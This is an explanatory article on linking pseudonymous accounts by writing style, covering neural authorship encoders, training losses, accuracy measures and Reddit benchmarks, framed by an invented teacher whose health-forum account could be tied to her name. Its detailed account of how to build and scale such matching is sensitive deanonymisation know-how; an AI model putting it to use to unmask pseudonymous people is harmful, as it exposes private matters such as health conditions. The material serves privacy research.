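# Linking pseudonymous social media accounts with learned embeddings, and the consequences for privacy

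## What account linking is and how it is measured

Account linking is the task of deciding whether two online accounts belong to the same person. It matters most for pseudonymous accounts, which have a lasting username but show no real name. Older methods count words and other features of an account's posts. Newer methods, from 2019 on, use a neural network to turn each account's posts into a list of numbers, then measure the distance between the two lists.

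Ines, an invented example, teaches at a secondary school and has two accounts. She uses her main account, on a large discussion site, to write about cycling, detective novels and her city's buses. She uses the other, on a health forum, to write about living with bipolar disorder. The two usernames have nothing in common, and neither includes her name. But six years ago she advertised a school concert from the main account, and that post links to a staff page that names her.

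### Three tasks

A search for Ines can start from different ends. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, keep three tasks apart (an LLM, or large language model, is a general-purpose text model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini):

- Linking two pseudonyms. Someone reads the forum account and looks for other accounts by the same writer, without yet caring who she is.
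- Finding a known person's pseudonym. A colleague knows Ines by name and wants to find out what she posts in secret.
- Naming the person behind a pseudonym. Someone starts from the forum account and wants to know whose it is.

Deanonymisation means connecting a pseudonymous account to a real identity. It includes both finding Ines's secret account and putting a name to it. The available evidence depends on the task. The colleague may have little more than Ines's CV, and so must rely mostly on facts about her life. Someone comparing two accounts has posts from both, and can also use habits of wording and timing.

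Linking two pseudonyms doesn't yield a name by itself, but one link can be enough to find one. Whoever connects Ines's forum account to her main account can scroll back to the concert post and read her name on the staff page. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) makes the general point that once someone has tied a piece of data to a real identity, any connection between that data and a pseudonym breaks the pseudonym's anonymity. Ines's forum account is therefore only as safe as the most revealing account that a method can link to it. Opening a new forum account next year wouldn't help her much if she wrote as she does now, because the new posts would resemble the main account just as the old ones do.

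### Embeddings, queries and candidate pools

The neural network in these systems is an encoder that turns posts into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) of fixed length. In *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021) give their encoder a sample of one account's posts, which can be anything from a single post to months of activity. The distance between two embeddings represents how similar the two samples are.

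Their embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose the embedding is (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) for Ines's forum account, (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) for her main account and (0.9, 0.1, 1.0) for a stranger's account. The straight-line distance from the forum account is about 0.14 to the main account and 1.10 to the stranger's. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name. Training, which the next section explains, places samples from the same account close together.

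The query is the account that someone wants to match, here the forum account. The candidate pool is the set of accounts they search, here every active account on the discussion site. A system can rank the whole pool by distance from the query, or it can apply a threshold and either report a match or abstain. Khan and colleagues test both, because a platform that wants to enforce a ban on a returning user has to decide whether two accounts match, and a ranking alone is not enough for that.

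In closed-set matching, the true author is always on a fixed list, and the method was trained on samples from everyone on it. In open-set matching, the authors did not appear in training, and the true match may be absent from the pool. Ines's case is open in both respects. No one trained a model on her accounts in particular, and a person who starts from the health forum account cannot know whether its author uses the discussion site at all.

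Published tests often relax only one of the assumptions. Andrews and Bishop (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*, tested their encoder on many users who were not in its training data, but every query had exactly one true match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues use the same setup in most of their experiments, which they call a best-case scenario. Such a test measures how often a method finds a match that exists, but not what the method does with a query that has no match.

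### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a researcher takes 200 accounts from the health forum, including Ines's, and searches the discussion site for a match to each. The owners of 100 of these accounts also have an account there. The method reports 50 matches, 40 of them correct, and abstains on the other 150 accounts.

Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is the share of existing matches that the method finds, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Low recall protects Ines, while low precision hurts a stranger who may be mistaken for the author of her posts about bipolar disorder. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so either figure alone is not very informative. Lermen and colleagues report the two together, for example as recall at 90% precision.

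Rankings need other measures. Recall at k is the share of queries whose true match appears among the first k candidates. If four queries have their true matches at positions 1, 2, 5 and 20, recall at 1 is 25% and recall at 8 is 75%. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by each true match's position, which in this example is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) / 4, or about 0.44. It is most sensitive to changes at the top of the ranking. Moving a match from position 2 to position 1 adds 0.125, while moving one from position 20 to position 5 adds less than 0.04.

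Both ranking measures apply only when a true match exists. If Ines had no account on the discussion site, someone else's account would still rank first.

The equal error rate applies to yes-or-no decisions about whether two accounts share an author. For example, a test might contain 100 pairs that share an author and 1,000 that do not. At a strict threshold, the method misses 30 of the true pairs (30%) and wrongly accepts 20 of the others (2%). At a looser threshold, it misses 10 (10%) and wrongly accepts 100 (10%). The two error rates are now equal, so the equal error rate is 10%.

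At this threshold, the method reports 90 correct matches and 100 false ones, a precision of 47% despite an error rate that sounds respectable. Pairs of strangers outnumber true pairs ten to one in the example, and the imbalance is far larger in a real population. An equal error rate is useful for comparing two encoders on the same data, but it is a poor guide to what happens when someone acts on the matches.

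Khan and colleagues add a measure that takes the imbalance into account, the detection cost:

cost = π × (cost of a miss) × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false match) × (false match rate)

Here π is the assumed probability that a pair shares an author. They set it at 0.05 and count a false match as twice as bad as a miss, because they consider banning an innocent user worse than overlooking a banned one. With these values, the weighted error is 0.195 at the looser threshold in the example and 0.053 at the strict one. The threshold at which the two error rates are equal is therefore a poor choice, at least for anyone who shares these priorities.

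### From word counts to encoders

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, took its modern form in the early 1960s, when the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace worked out who had written the disputed Federalist Papers, essays on the proposed US Constitution published under a shared pseudonym. Narayanan's blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) explains the principle with "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which people use in different proportions. Ines's proportion provides less than one bit of information, where one bit is enough to halve a list of suspects. Picking one author out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so a profile has to combine many such markers.

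Early methods relied on very common words, including function words (grammatical words such as "of", "but" and "which"). Burrows's Delta, from 2002, calculates how many standard deviations each common word's rate in a text is above or below the average, then averages the absolute differences in these values between two texts. Other methods count short character sequences, which can capture spelling ("nis" in "organisation", "niz" in "organization"), punctuation, word endings or emoticons. All of these counts are affected by subject matter, as Wang (2026) stresses in the survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*.

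Classical methods also work best when there are few candidates. Wang cites one that was right almost every time with two candidates, but 46% of the time with 10,000 bloggers.

A separate line of work dealt with structured data rather than prose. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov asked how much an attacker needed to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their algorithm compared the few ratings and dates the attacker knew with every record, and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if its score exceeded the second-best score by at least 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

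Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. The two researchers simulated the attacker's knowledge in these tests by drawing it from the Netflix records themselves. As a proof of concept with outside data, they also checked a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, where ratings are public, and found two whose Netflix records stood out by about 28 and 15 standard deviations.

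Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) combined the two lines of research in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. They reduced blog posts to about 1,200 features of style and searched 100,000 blogs, whereas earlier work on style alone had stopped at about 300 authors. Given three posts, their method ranked the right blog first in 20% of cases and in the top 20 in about 35%. When they let the method abstain, using a confidence measure much like the margin from the Netflix study, precision rose from 20% to over 80%, while recall only halved.

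In all this work, people chose the features. In 2019, Andrews and Bishop trained a neural network to learn them instead. Their encoder takes 16 posts at a time, along with the hour and community of each post, and learns which patterns persist in an account. Because it learns a general measure of similarity rather than a fixed list of authors, it can embed accounts created after training ended. Khan and colleagues then extended the approach to samples of varying size.

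### Why the right answers are hard to get

To score these methods, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which accounts share an author. People like Ines do not provide it. She has told no one about the forum account, and a researcher who tried to confirm a guess about her would be doing the harm under study. Narayanan and Shmatikov found statistically very strong matches for their two IMDb users but had no way to check them. Lermen and colleagues chose not to run their method on any truly pseudonymous Reddit or Hacker News account.

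Treating each username as one author does not solve the problem either, since one person may hold several accounts and several people may share one. Andrews and Bishop do this in training and accept some noise. In a test, the noise can cause a correct match to be counted as an error. If Ines's two accounts had separate labels, a method that correctly placed them side by side would score lower.

Researchers therefore use two substitutes. One is to split a single account in two and test whether the method can match the halves. The 2012 blog study did this by holding back three posts from a blog. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit histories by community, or by date with a year's gap between the halves. The correct match is known for certain, but both halves come from one account with one public persona. In contrast, Ines writes about different subjects on the health forum and the discussion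 site, and perhaps in a different tone.

The other substitute is to take accounts that their owners have openly connected and remove the connection. For the blog study, Narayanan and colleagues found about 2,000 pairs of blogs through Google profiles that listed more than one. Lermen and colleagues used Hacker News members who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. These are separate accounts, which is closer to Ines's situation, but their owners were not hiding the connection.

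The blog study gives an idea of how much the choice matters. Accuracy was 20% when the query was three posts from the same blog as its match, and about 12% when it was the author's entire other blog, even though that query contained more text.

Lermen and colleagues concede that both substitutes may overstate recall. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real pseudonymous accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often there. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the attacker's method being well calibrated for those accounts. A cautious writer who reveals little may resemble many strangers, and the method must then assign low confidence to its best match and make no guess.

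Wikipedia provides a rarer kind of evidence, because its editors investigate one another for running several accounts under false pretences. Andrews and Bishop tested their encoder on pairs of accounts from these cases, and in many of them the owner was actively trying to avoid detection. The test treats other editors' verdicts as the correct answers, although they may be wrong, and accounts that nobody suspected are missing from the data.

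## How a neural encoder learns to match accounts

Researchers need verified pairs of accounts to test an encoder, but not to train one. Training requires many sets of posts that share an author, and each username on a public site provides such a set, because one person presumably wrote everything under it. Khan and colleagues gathered comments from about a million Reddit accounts and used the account names as labels, so nobody had to label the posts by hand. Some of these labels are wrong, but two accounts drawn at random from a million will almost never have the same owner, so nearly all the comparisons in training are correct.

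Because so much text was available, the researchers trained the network on Reddit alone, starting with random values for its weights (its adjustable numbers). Most language systems start from a network that has already learned English from books and web pages.

### From posts to a single vector

Suppose the encoder receives 16 of Ines's posts from the discussion site. It first cuts each post into subword tokens, which are whole words if common and fragments if rare, and keeps the first 32. The average Reddit post has about 43 tokens, so the encoder discards the end of many posts. Khan and colleagues also tried taking 32 tokens from a random place in each post, with similar results. Vocabulary size mattered more. Theirs has 65,536 tokens, and smaller vocabularies gave worse matches, probably because they break words into more pieces, so 32 tokens cover less text. Accuracy fell by more than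 two thirds when they used single bytes as tokens, 32 of which hold only five or six English words.

The encoder replaces each token with a vector of 512 numbers, then slides small filters, called convolutions, along the sequence. Each filter covers two, three or four neighbouring tokens at a time and gives a high score wherever a certain pattern appears. One filter might respond to "to be honest" and another to a doubled exclamation mark. The encoder keeps only each filter's highest score in the post, so the result records how strongly a pattern occurred but not where. Wider filters made the matches worse, which suggests that this kind of network gets most of its usable information from short phrases.

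Next, the encoder adds the post's forum and the hour it was posted, from 0 to 23. Each of the 2,048 most common subreddits (Reddit's topical forums) has its own learned vector, and all the rest share one. Forum names don't help link Ines's two accounts, because the accounts are on different sites, but the hour could help if both sites show it. In their linking tests, Khan and colleagues left out the forum and compared accounts within a single subreddit, so that the encoder could not match accounts by where people post.

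The encoder now has 16 vectors, one per post. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted mixture of all 16, with weights that depend on how the posts relate to one another. The encoder then takes the highest value in each position across the 16 vectors and passes the result through two more layers, which produce one vector of 1,024 numbers for the whole sample.

A simpler design embeds each post separately and averages the results. Khan and colleagues also tested this design, and its mean reciprocal rank for 16 posts was 0.35, compared with 0.63 for the encoder that reads the posts together. A single comment is often too short to reveal much about who wrote it, and the embeddings of single comments from one account tend to scatter.

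The full encoder has about 45 million weights, which is small by current standards. Training took around three days on two graphics processors.

### Training by comparison

Before training, the embeddings are meaningless because they come from random weights. Contrastive training improves them by comparing samples by the same author with samples by different authors. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) notes that the early neural encoders for authorship share this approach, although their formulas differ.

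Khan and colleagues mainly use the triplet loss, which comes from face recognition. A triplet consists of an anchor (a sample from one account), a positive (another sample from the same account) and a negative (a sample from a different account). The loss is a number that measures how far the encoder is from the desired result:

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d(a, p) is the distance from the anchor to the positive, d(a, n) is the distance from the anchor to the negative, and m is a margin, set at 0.2. The loss is zero only if the negative is at least m farther from the anchor than the positive is.

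Suppose one of Ines's samples is 0.6 from another of her samples and 0.7 from a stranger's. Her own sample is closer, as it should be, but only by 0.1, so the loss is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.1. The training program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Later in training, the distances might be 0.4 and 0.9. The sum is then −0.3, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the weights.

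The margin also rules out a useless solution in which the encoder gives every account the same embedding. All distances would then be zero, so without the margin the encoder would have a perfect loss of zero. With the margin, its loss is 0.2 on every triplet. The margin's exact value matters less. Khan and colleagues tried margins from 0.1 to 0.8, and the results barely changed.

Most triplets soon stop being useful for training. For example, if the negative is someone who writes about car engines in capital letters, a half-trained encoder will already place him far from Ines. Khan and colleagues therefore train on semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. If the positive is at 0.6, the semi-hard negatives are those between 0.6 and 0.8, including the stranger at 0.7.

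In face recognition, training on the hardest negatives, the strangers who are closer to the anchor than the positive is, can push a network towards the useless solution early in training. Usernames add another problem because one person can have several. If a supposed stranger's posts look more like Ines's than her own other posts do, the most likely explanation may be that Ines has another account on the site. Training on that pair would teach the encoder to separate two accounts it ought to match.

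### Why a classifier does not scale

Andrews and Bishop, whose 2019 encoder was the basis for this one, trained theirs differently. They attached a classifier with one output for each author in the training data, which predicted who wrote each sample. After training, they discarded the classifier and kept the encoder.

Their best version gives each author a direction in the embedding space, and a sample's embedding has to point closer to its own author's direction than to anyone else's. To make this harder, they add 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between the embedding and the correct direction before comparing, which serves the same purpose as the margin in the triplet loss. Without this addition, the encoder did no better than an older network they had adapted for comparison.

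The drawback of the classifier is its size, which grows with the number of accounts. Andrews and Bishop had 120,601 authors and embeddings of 512 numbers, so their classifier needed about 62 million weights, roughly three times as many as the encoder. For Khan and colleagues, with 1.07 million accounts and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, a classifier would have needed about 1.1 billion weights and calculated a score for every account at each training step. The triplet loss avoids this by comparing three embeddings at a time, however many accounts there are.

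Khan and colleagues reported clearly better rankings than the 2019 encoder's and thought the larger dataset was the most likely reason. That is plausible, but they also changed the attention layer and the way they chose samples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. The choice of loss seems to matter less, at least among losses that scale. A second loss, which directly rewards placing correct matches near the top of a ranking, was hardly any better than the triplet loss.

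### Choosing the samples

The 2019 encoder always took 16 posts. This is awkward for enforcing bans, where a platform wants to compare a banned account's long history with the first few posts of a new account. Khan and colleagues therefore vary the size of training samples from 1 to 16 posts. They favour larger samples, averaging about 12 posts, because these contain more evidence and the encoder learns faster from them.

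On samples of 16 posts, the variable encoder did as well as one trained only on samples of that size. It can also handle samples larger than any it was trained on, and in the linking tests it embedded 100 posts at once.

The samples also come from different times. If the anchor and the positive both came from a week when Ines wrote only about a bus strike, the encoder could match them by the word "strike", which would not help it recognize her posts a month later. Andrews and Bishop drew samples at random from an account's whole history, so that the anchor might be about the strike and the positive about a detective novel. The encoder can then bring the two embeddings together only by using features that appear in both.

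In their Reddit data this history covered one month. Khan and colleagues used a full year, which gives passing topics more time to drop out, but lasting interests remain in both cases. If Ines writes about cycling all year, cycling is as good a clue as her punctuation, and the loss does not favor either one.

The trained encoder holds no list of authors, so it also works for new people, to the extent that they differ from one another in the same ways as the people in the training data. Many writers omit apostrophes, many post at midnight, and many begin sentences with "Honestly", but few do all three. An encoder that has learned to detect each habit can represent a combination that was absent from its training data. In Andrews and Bishop's test, accuracy for authors missing from the training data was only slightly below overall accuracy.

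### Searching a large pool

Once every account has a vector, the computer finds matches with a nearest-neighbour search. It measures the distance from the query account's vector to each vector in the pool and returns the closest ones. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes up about 4 kilobytes, so the vectors for a million accounts take up about 4 gigabytes, less than the memory of an ordinary laptop.

An encoder has to run far fewer times than a network that reads two texts together and scores the pair, as *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains. The pair-scoring network runs once for every pairing of a query with a candidate, while an encoder runs once for each query and once for each candidate. To compare 200 health forum accounts with a million accounts on the discussion site, a pair-scoring network would have to run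 200 million times, and an encoder 1,000,200 times. The encoder method still requires calculating 200 million distances, but each takes only a few thousand elementary operations, and a graphics processor can finish them all within seconds.

For still larger pools, Andrews and Bishop point to approximate nearest-neighbour methods. One family of these, locality-sensitive hashing, sorts the vectors into buckets so that nearby vectors usually share a bucket. A query is then compared only with the vectors in its own bucket, so there is a small risk of missing the true nearest neighbour.

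Almost all the computation goes into embedding the pool of accounts, which only has to be done once. Each query after that takes one run of the encoder and one search, so someone who has built an index to look for a single account can look for thousands more with almost no extra computation.

### LUAR and the move to transformers

In *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) then replaced the convolutions with a transformer, a network in which each token's representation can draw on every other token in the text. They started with a transformer that other researchers had trained to compare the meanings of sentences, and trained all its weights further on authorship. Later papers call the resulting encoder LUAR.

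LUAR uses only the text of posts, not the forum or time of posting, so it can compare accounts on sites that have nothing else in common. It takes a random run of 32 consecutive tokens from each of up to 16 posts and produces a single vector of 512 numbers. In the test that best isolates the effect of the new design, which used the same Reddit data for both kinds of network, the transformer ranked the right account in the top eight for 66% of queries, compared with 56% for the convolutional version. Part of the gain may come from the transformer's earlier training on general text.

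The loss changed as well. Each training batch contains two samples from each of 128 authors, or 256 in all. For every sample there is one match in the batch and 254 samples by other people, and the loss takes them all into account:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(s / τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the sample and its match, and the sum runs over the similarities s between the sample and all the others in the batch, including the match. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. The temperature τ, set at 0.01, controls how much small differences in similarity count.

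Suppose a sample has a similarity of 0.80 to its match, 0.79 to one stranger and 0.70 to another. Relative to the match, the first stranger adds 0.37 to the sum and the second adds 0.00005. The fraction in brackets is about 1 / 1.37, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Nearly all of the loss comes from the stranger at 0.79. Because the formula gives near misses the most weight, the training program does not need to look for semi-hard negatives. Rivera Soto and colleagues note that the triplet loss is a special case of this family.

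"Learning Universal Authorship Representations" concluded that such encoders do not, in general, transfer well to kinds of text they were not trained on. The encoder trained on Reddit worked fairly well on Amazon reviews and fan fiction, but those trained on Amazon reviews or fan fiction did much worse on Reddit. The paper attributes the difference partly to the amount of data and partly to Reddit's wider range of subjects, which makes subject matter a less reliable cue for matching accounts during training.

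*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses LUAR to measure how well language models imitate particular writers, after first testing it on blogs. With five posts per sample, LUAR scored two samples by the same author higher than two by different authors 96% of the time, compared with 76% for single posts.

*Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho, 2023) describes STAR, which also uses a transformer, but a larger one than LUAR's. STAR reads up to 512 tokens at a time and compares 16,384 texts in each batch. It trains on about 73,000 authors, fewer than LUAR, but they come from Twitter, Reddit, blogs and out-of-copyright books. The researchers replaced links and usernames in the tweets with neutral markers, since an encoder could otherwise recognise people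 by the friends they mention.

*Layered Insights* (2025) extends LUAR by using several of the transformer's layers instead of only the last. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting layers this way brought only marginal gains in earlier work, and locates the main loss of information in how the encoder combines and compares token vectors. It tests a standard encoder, which averages the vectors of all the tokens in a passage into one, against an encoder that keeps a vector for every token, finds the most similar one in the other passage, and adds up the similarities. With the same starting network, data and loss function, the second encoder found 49% of matches among its first 20 candidates, against 12% for the standard encoder.

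Averaging discards token order, so two passages with the same token vectors in a different sequence have the same average. During training, it also spreads each correction equally across all tokens, while the token-by-token method corrects only the tokens in a best match. The token-by-token method performed better in the experiments, but these used scholarly papers, and the gap may be different for samples of 16 short posts. It also loses much of the efficiency of nearest-neighbour search, because a passage of 130 tokens requires about 130 vectors instead of one.

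### Encoders built to favour style

Even samples from different months often share a subject, and an encoder trained on them will use that subject to match them. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for style encoders, describes several attempts to prevent this by changing the training pairs. CISR (2022) learns only from positive pairs in which one author writes about two different topics. StyleDistance (2025) uses artificial texts, some with the same style but different content and some with the same content but a different style. LISA (2023) aims instead to make the numbers in the embedding interpretable as traits of style.

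Suppressing subject matter removes clues that can help match texts by the same author. In STEB's searches for other texts by the same author, where those clues were available, a version of LUAR had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78, against 0.50 for StyleDistance and 0.46 for CISR. No encoder was best at everything, though. CISR and StyleDistance did better than LUAR when the pairs shared no content, although StyleDistance led by only about one point.

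Encoders that use subject matter are therefore the greater threat to someone who writes about cycling under two names. Ines's accounts share almost no subjects, so her case is closer to the one where style encoders have their small advantage.

### Encoders for other languages

Until recently, nearly all of this work used English text, because few other languages had large collections of text with known authors. Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, trained one encoder on text by more than 4.5 million authors in 36 languages and made two changes to the usual procedure.

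One training method hides some of the less frequent tokens at random, so that the encoder relies less on subject matter and more on common words such as "of" and "but". Tokens can be chosen by frequency in any language, whereas choosing them by part of speech requires a tool that may not exist for Kazakh, for example. The LUAR team had tried to hide topic words by frequency in 2021 but had trouble finding suitable thresholds.

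The other change is to fill each batch with texts in one language. In a mixed batch, most negatives for a Spanish text would be in other languages, and the encoder could reject them without learning anything about authors.

The shared encoder did better than encoders trained on a single language in 21 of 22 languages other than English, with the largest gains in the languages with the least data. Training on Spanish and Russian may therefore make a Georgian writer easier to match. However, all the non-English text came from Wikipedia articles and discussion pages, and the results may differ for social media posts.

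The STEB results seem to contradict this success. On texts in six European languages other than English, multilingual encoders trailed several built for English. But the ranking depended on how the test treated long texts. When the researchers cut each text off at a fixed length, the encoder from Kim and colleagues came first, but when they split long texts into pieces and averaged the embeddings, StyleDistance and CISR ranked highest.

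*IDIOLEX* (Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) trained separate encoders for Arabic and Spanish and drew more labels from the same free source. Where a triplet distinguishes only same author from different author, *IDIOLEX* grades the closeness of two sentences in four steps, based on where on Reddit they appeared: the same comment, the same author, the same regional community, or a different region. The loss penalises the encoder unless closer pairs are more similar than distant ones by a sufficient margin. In a second stage of training, the encoder also has to predict dialect features that a language model has marked in the sentences. Both kinds of supervision teach it to recognise where a writer comes from as well as who the writer is.

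### Large language models as encoders

The encoders described so far mostly have between 20 million and 600 million weights. Agarwal and colleagues tested far larger networks. They turned language models with 0.6 to 12 billion weights, which normally predict the next token, into encoders. For each document, they averaged the vectors in the model's last layer, then used one more layer to reduce the result to half as many dimensions. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones, which made training practical.

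Much of the procedure comes from SADIRI, an earlier and smaller encoder. The procedure selects the two documents by each author that are least alike in subject, and groups similar documents by different authors into the same batch so that most negatives are difficult. The training set has about 198,000 authors, with two documents each.

They tested the encoders on texts from HIATUS, a US intelligence research programme on identifying authors and protecting their privacy. Participants wrote the queries and their matches specially for the programme, and the rest of the pool came from the web. The query and its match always belonged to different genres, such as a set of instructions and a news report. All the documents had at least 80 words, and every query had a match in the pool. For long documents, the largest model placed a correct match among the first eight results for 42% of queries,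 compared with 26% for SADIRI. For medium-length documents, the figures were 60% and 34%. Accuracy rose steadily with model size, and the smallest language model was about as good as SADIRI, so the improvement seems to come from scale rather than from using a language model. The largest model was about six times slower to run than SADIRI's network.

For many queries, the right document was among the first 100 but not the first eight. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had a second language model read the query together with each of the top 100 candidates and reorder them, which raised the two figures to 48% and 68%. In one version, all the negative examples used to train this second model resembled the query in subject while the positive example did not, so the model learned to mark down anything on the same subject. Its reordering made the rankings worse.

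*GerAV* (2026) also finds that larger language models are generally better at deciding whether two texts share an author. It reports that models fine-tuned on German posts from Twitter and Reddit outperform earlier methods at this task.

Another approach is to prompt a general-purpose model to match accounts, but this takes a lot of computation for large pools. In a small comparison by the STEB researchers, LUAR put the right author first for 83% of queries, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, did so for 59%. The researchers estimate that LUAR needed less than a 750th of the computation.

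Some of an encoder's ability to match authors seems to exist before it is trained on authorship. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 models in ten languages without training them further. Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, ranked a text by the same author among its top five candidates for 25.4% of queries, compared with 25.8% for the best model in the test. Kulumba and colleagues similarly found that word length, punctuation and other features of style could be read from an encoder that had not been trained on authorship.

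In STEB, by contrast, untrained language models did worse than simple counts of short sequences at finding texts by the same author. The two papers used different models and also produced the vectors differently. AuthBench averaged over all the tokens in a text, while STEB used only the last token. Until someone runs the same models both ways, it is hard to say how much an untrained language model can reveal about who wrote a text.

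## Benchmark tests: how accurate matching is and what data it needs

In 2021, Khan and colleagues ran the first tests of account linking with an encoder trained on a million accounts. For training, they built the Million User Dataset, which contains 322 million Reddit comments by 1.07 million accounts. It covers July 2015 to June 2016 and includes every account that posted between 100 and 1,000 comments in that year. The lower limit ensured there was enough text to sample, and the upper limit kept out many bots and spammers. The average account posted about 300 comments in 22 subreddits.

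The researchers tested the encoder both on ranking a large pool of accounts and on linking, the yes-or-no decisions that enforcing a ban requires.

### Ranking 111,396 accounts

The ranking test uses data that Andrews and Bishop collected for their 2019 encoder, from 111,396 Reddit accounts active in September 2016. Each query is 16 comments by one account from the first half of the month. The pool contains 16 comments by each account from the second half, so each query has exactly one match.

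The new encoder's mean reciprocal rank was 0.637, compared with 0.520 for the 2019 encoder. It ranked the right account in the top eight for 76.5% of queries, compared with 65% for the 2019 encoder and 11% for TF-IDF, a standard method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. A random ranking would do so for less than 0.01%.

Whether the encoder saw the same people in training seems to matter little. About 62% of the test accounts were also in the 2019 encoder's training data. Only 35% were in the Million User Dataset, which was used to train the newer encoder, yet the newer encoder did better. When Andrews and Bishop limited their test to accounts absent from training, the mean reciprocal rank fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. Ines would therefore gain little by keeping her posts out of an encoder's training data.

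Andrews and Bishop also tested matching without a query. They took five samples from each of 5,000 accounts and clustered the 25,000 embeddings without specifying the number of accounts. They measured homogeneity, which is 1 if every group contains samples from only one account. Their encoder reached 0.70, and the older network they had adapted for comparison reached 0.39. A platform could use the same procedure to look for accounts with a common owner, with no particular person in mind.

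### Enforcing a ban

For the linking test, Khan and colleagues chose 100 accounts in a popular subreddit to stand in for banned users, and embedded 100 comments by each from November 2016. The encoder used each comment's text and the hour it was posted. They compared these embeddings with those of 5,000 accounts, including the same 100, each represented by its four most recent comments from the following six months. They ran the test in five subreddits and averaged the results. Because all the comments in each run came from one subreddit, different users were more likely to write about similar subjects, which made the task harder.

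| Method | Equal error rate | Detection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 34.1% | 0.971 |
| General-purpose sentence encoder | 36.3% | 0.981 |
| 2019 encoder | 24.7% | 0.999 |
| New encoder, trained on 1 to 8 posts | 16.9% | 0.848 |
| New encoder, trained on 1 to 16 posts | 13.2% | 0.792 |

With only four comments per candidate, the new encoder has an equal error rate well under half that of word counts. But only 100 of the 500,000 pairs in each run match, so at the equal-error threshold the encoder would accept about 66,000 false pairs along with 87 true ones.

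The detection cost weighs the two kinds of error, misses and false matches. The researchers assume that 5% of pairs match and give a miss a cost of 1. A system that links no accounts misses every true pair and makes no false matches, so its detection cost is 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05. Any system can achieve that, so the lowest cost over all thresholds cannot be higher than 0.05. The published costs run from 0.765 to 0.999, which makes sense only if the researchers divided the raw costs by 0.05. On that scale, linking no accounts has a cost of 1, and the best encoder's 0.792 is 21% lower.

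That is a modest gain, and the weights explain why. On the same scale, the formula becomes:

cost = miss rate + 38 × false match rate

One extra percentage point of false matches therefore cancels out a 38-point gain in recall. The encoder would have a cost of 0.79, for example, if it found 30% of the banned users and wrongly matched 0.24% of the strangers. At that rate, checking 5,000 accounts would flag 12 innocent ones for each banned user. The published cost is also the lowest across all thresholds, and a platform would not know in advance which threshold gives it.

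The 2019 encoder scored very differently on the two measures. Its equal error rate was clearly better than that of word counts, but its cost of 0.999 means that no threshold was noticeably better than linking no accounts. The test put the encoder at a disadvantage, because the encoder accepts only samples of 16 posts and the researchers had to pad the test's samples of four.

A platform could include banned users' old posts in its training data. Khan and colleagues repeated the test with query accounts that the encoder had seen in training. The cost fell slightly, to 0.765, but the equal error rate was 13.6%, no better than before. The figure for word counts also moved by two points between the runs, even though that method has no encoder to train. Differences of this size may therefore reflect which accounts were in each run.

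### Training accounts and posts per sample

The Million User Dataset has about nine times as many accounts as the 2019 encoder's training data. The improvement was largest when both encoders used only text, with the mean reciprocal rank rising from 0.200 to 0.372. An encoder probably needs text from many authors to learn which habits of wording distinguish people. But the encoder's design also changed, so these results can't be used to estimate how much another million accounts would help.

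The evidence on posts per sample is clearer. Mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.358 with 8 posts per sample to 0.516 with 12 and 0.632 with 16. In each test, the encoder was trained and tested on samples of the same size, so the gain could in principle come from training on larger samples rather than from having more posts to match.

A second version, trained on no more than 8 posts at a time, scored 0.349 on samples of 8 and 0.603 on samples of 16, so nearly all the improvement comes from the extra posts themselves.

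Doubling the number of posts from 8 to 16 improves accuracy far more than replacing the 2019 encoder with its successor. In the linking test, too, the error rate fell quickly as the candidate samples grew. An encoder has much less evidence for matching Ines if she has written eight posts on the health forum than if she has written sixteen, even if none of them reveals anything about her life.

### Text, hour and forum

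The best ranking results depend on when and where accounts post, as well as what they write. With text alone, the encoder from Khan and colleagues ranked the right account in the top eight for 51% of queries. Adding the hour of each post raised this to 59%, and adding the subreddit raised it to 76%.

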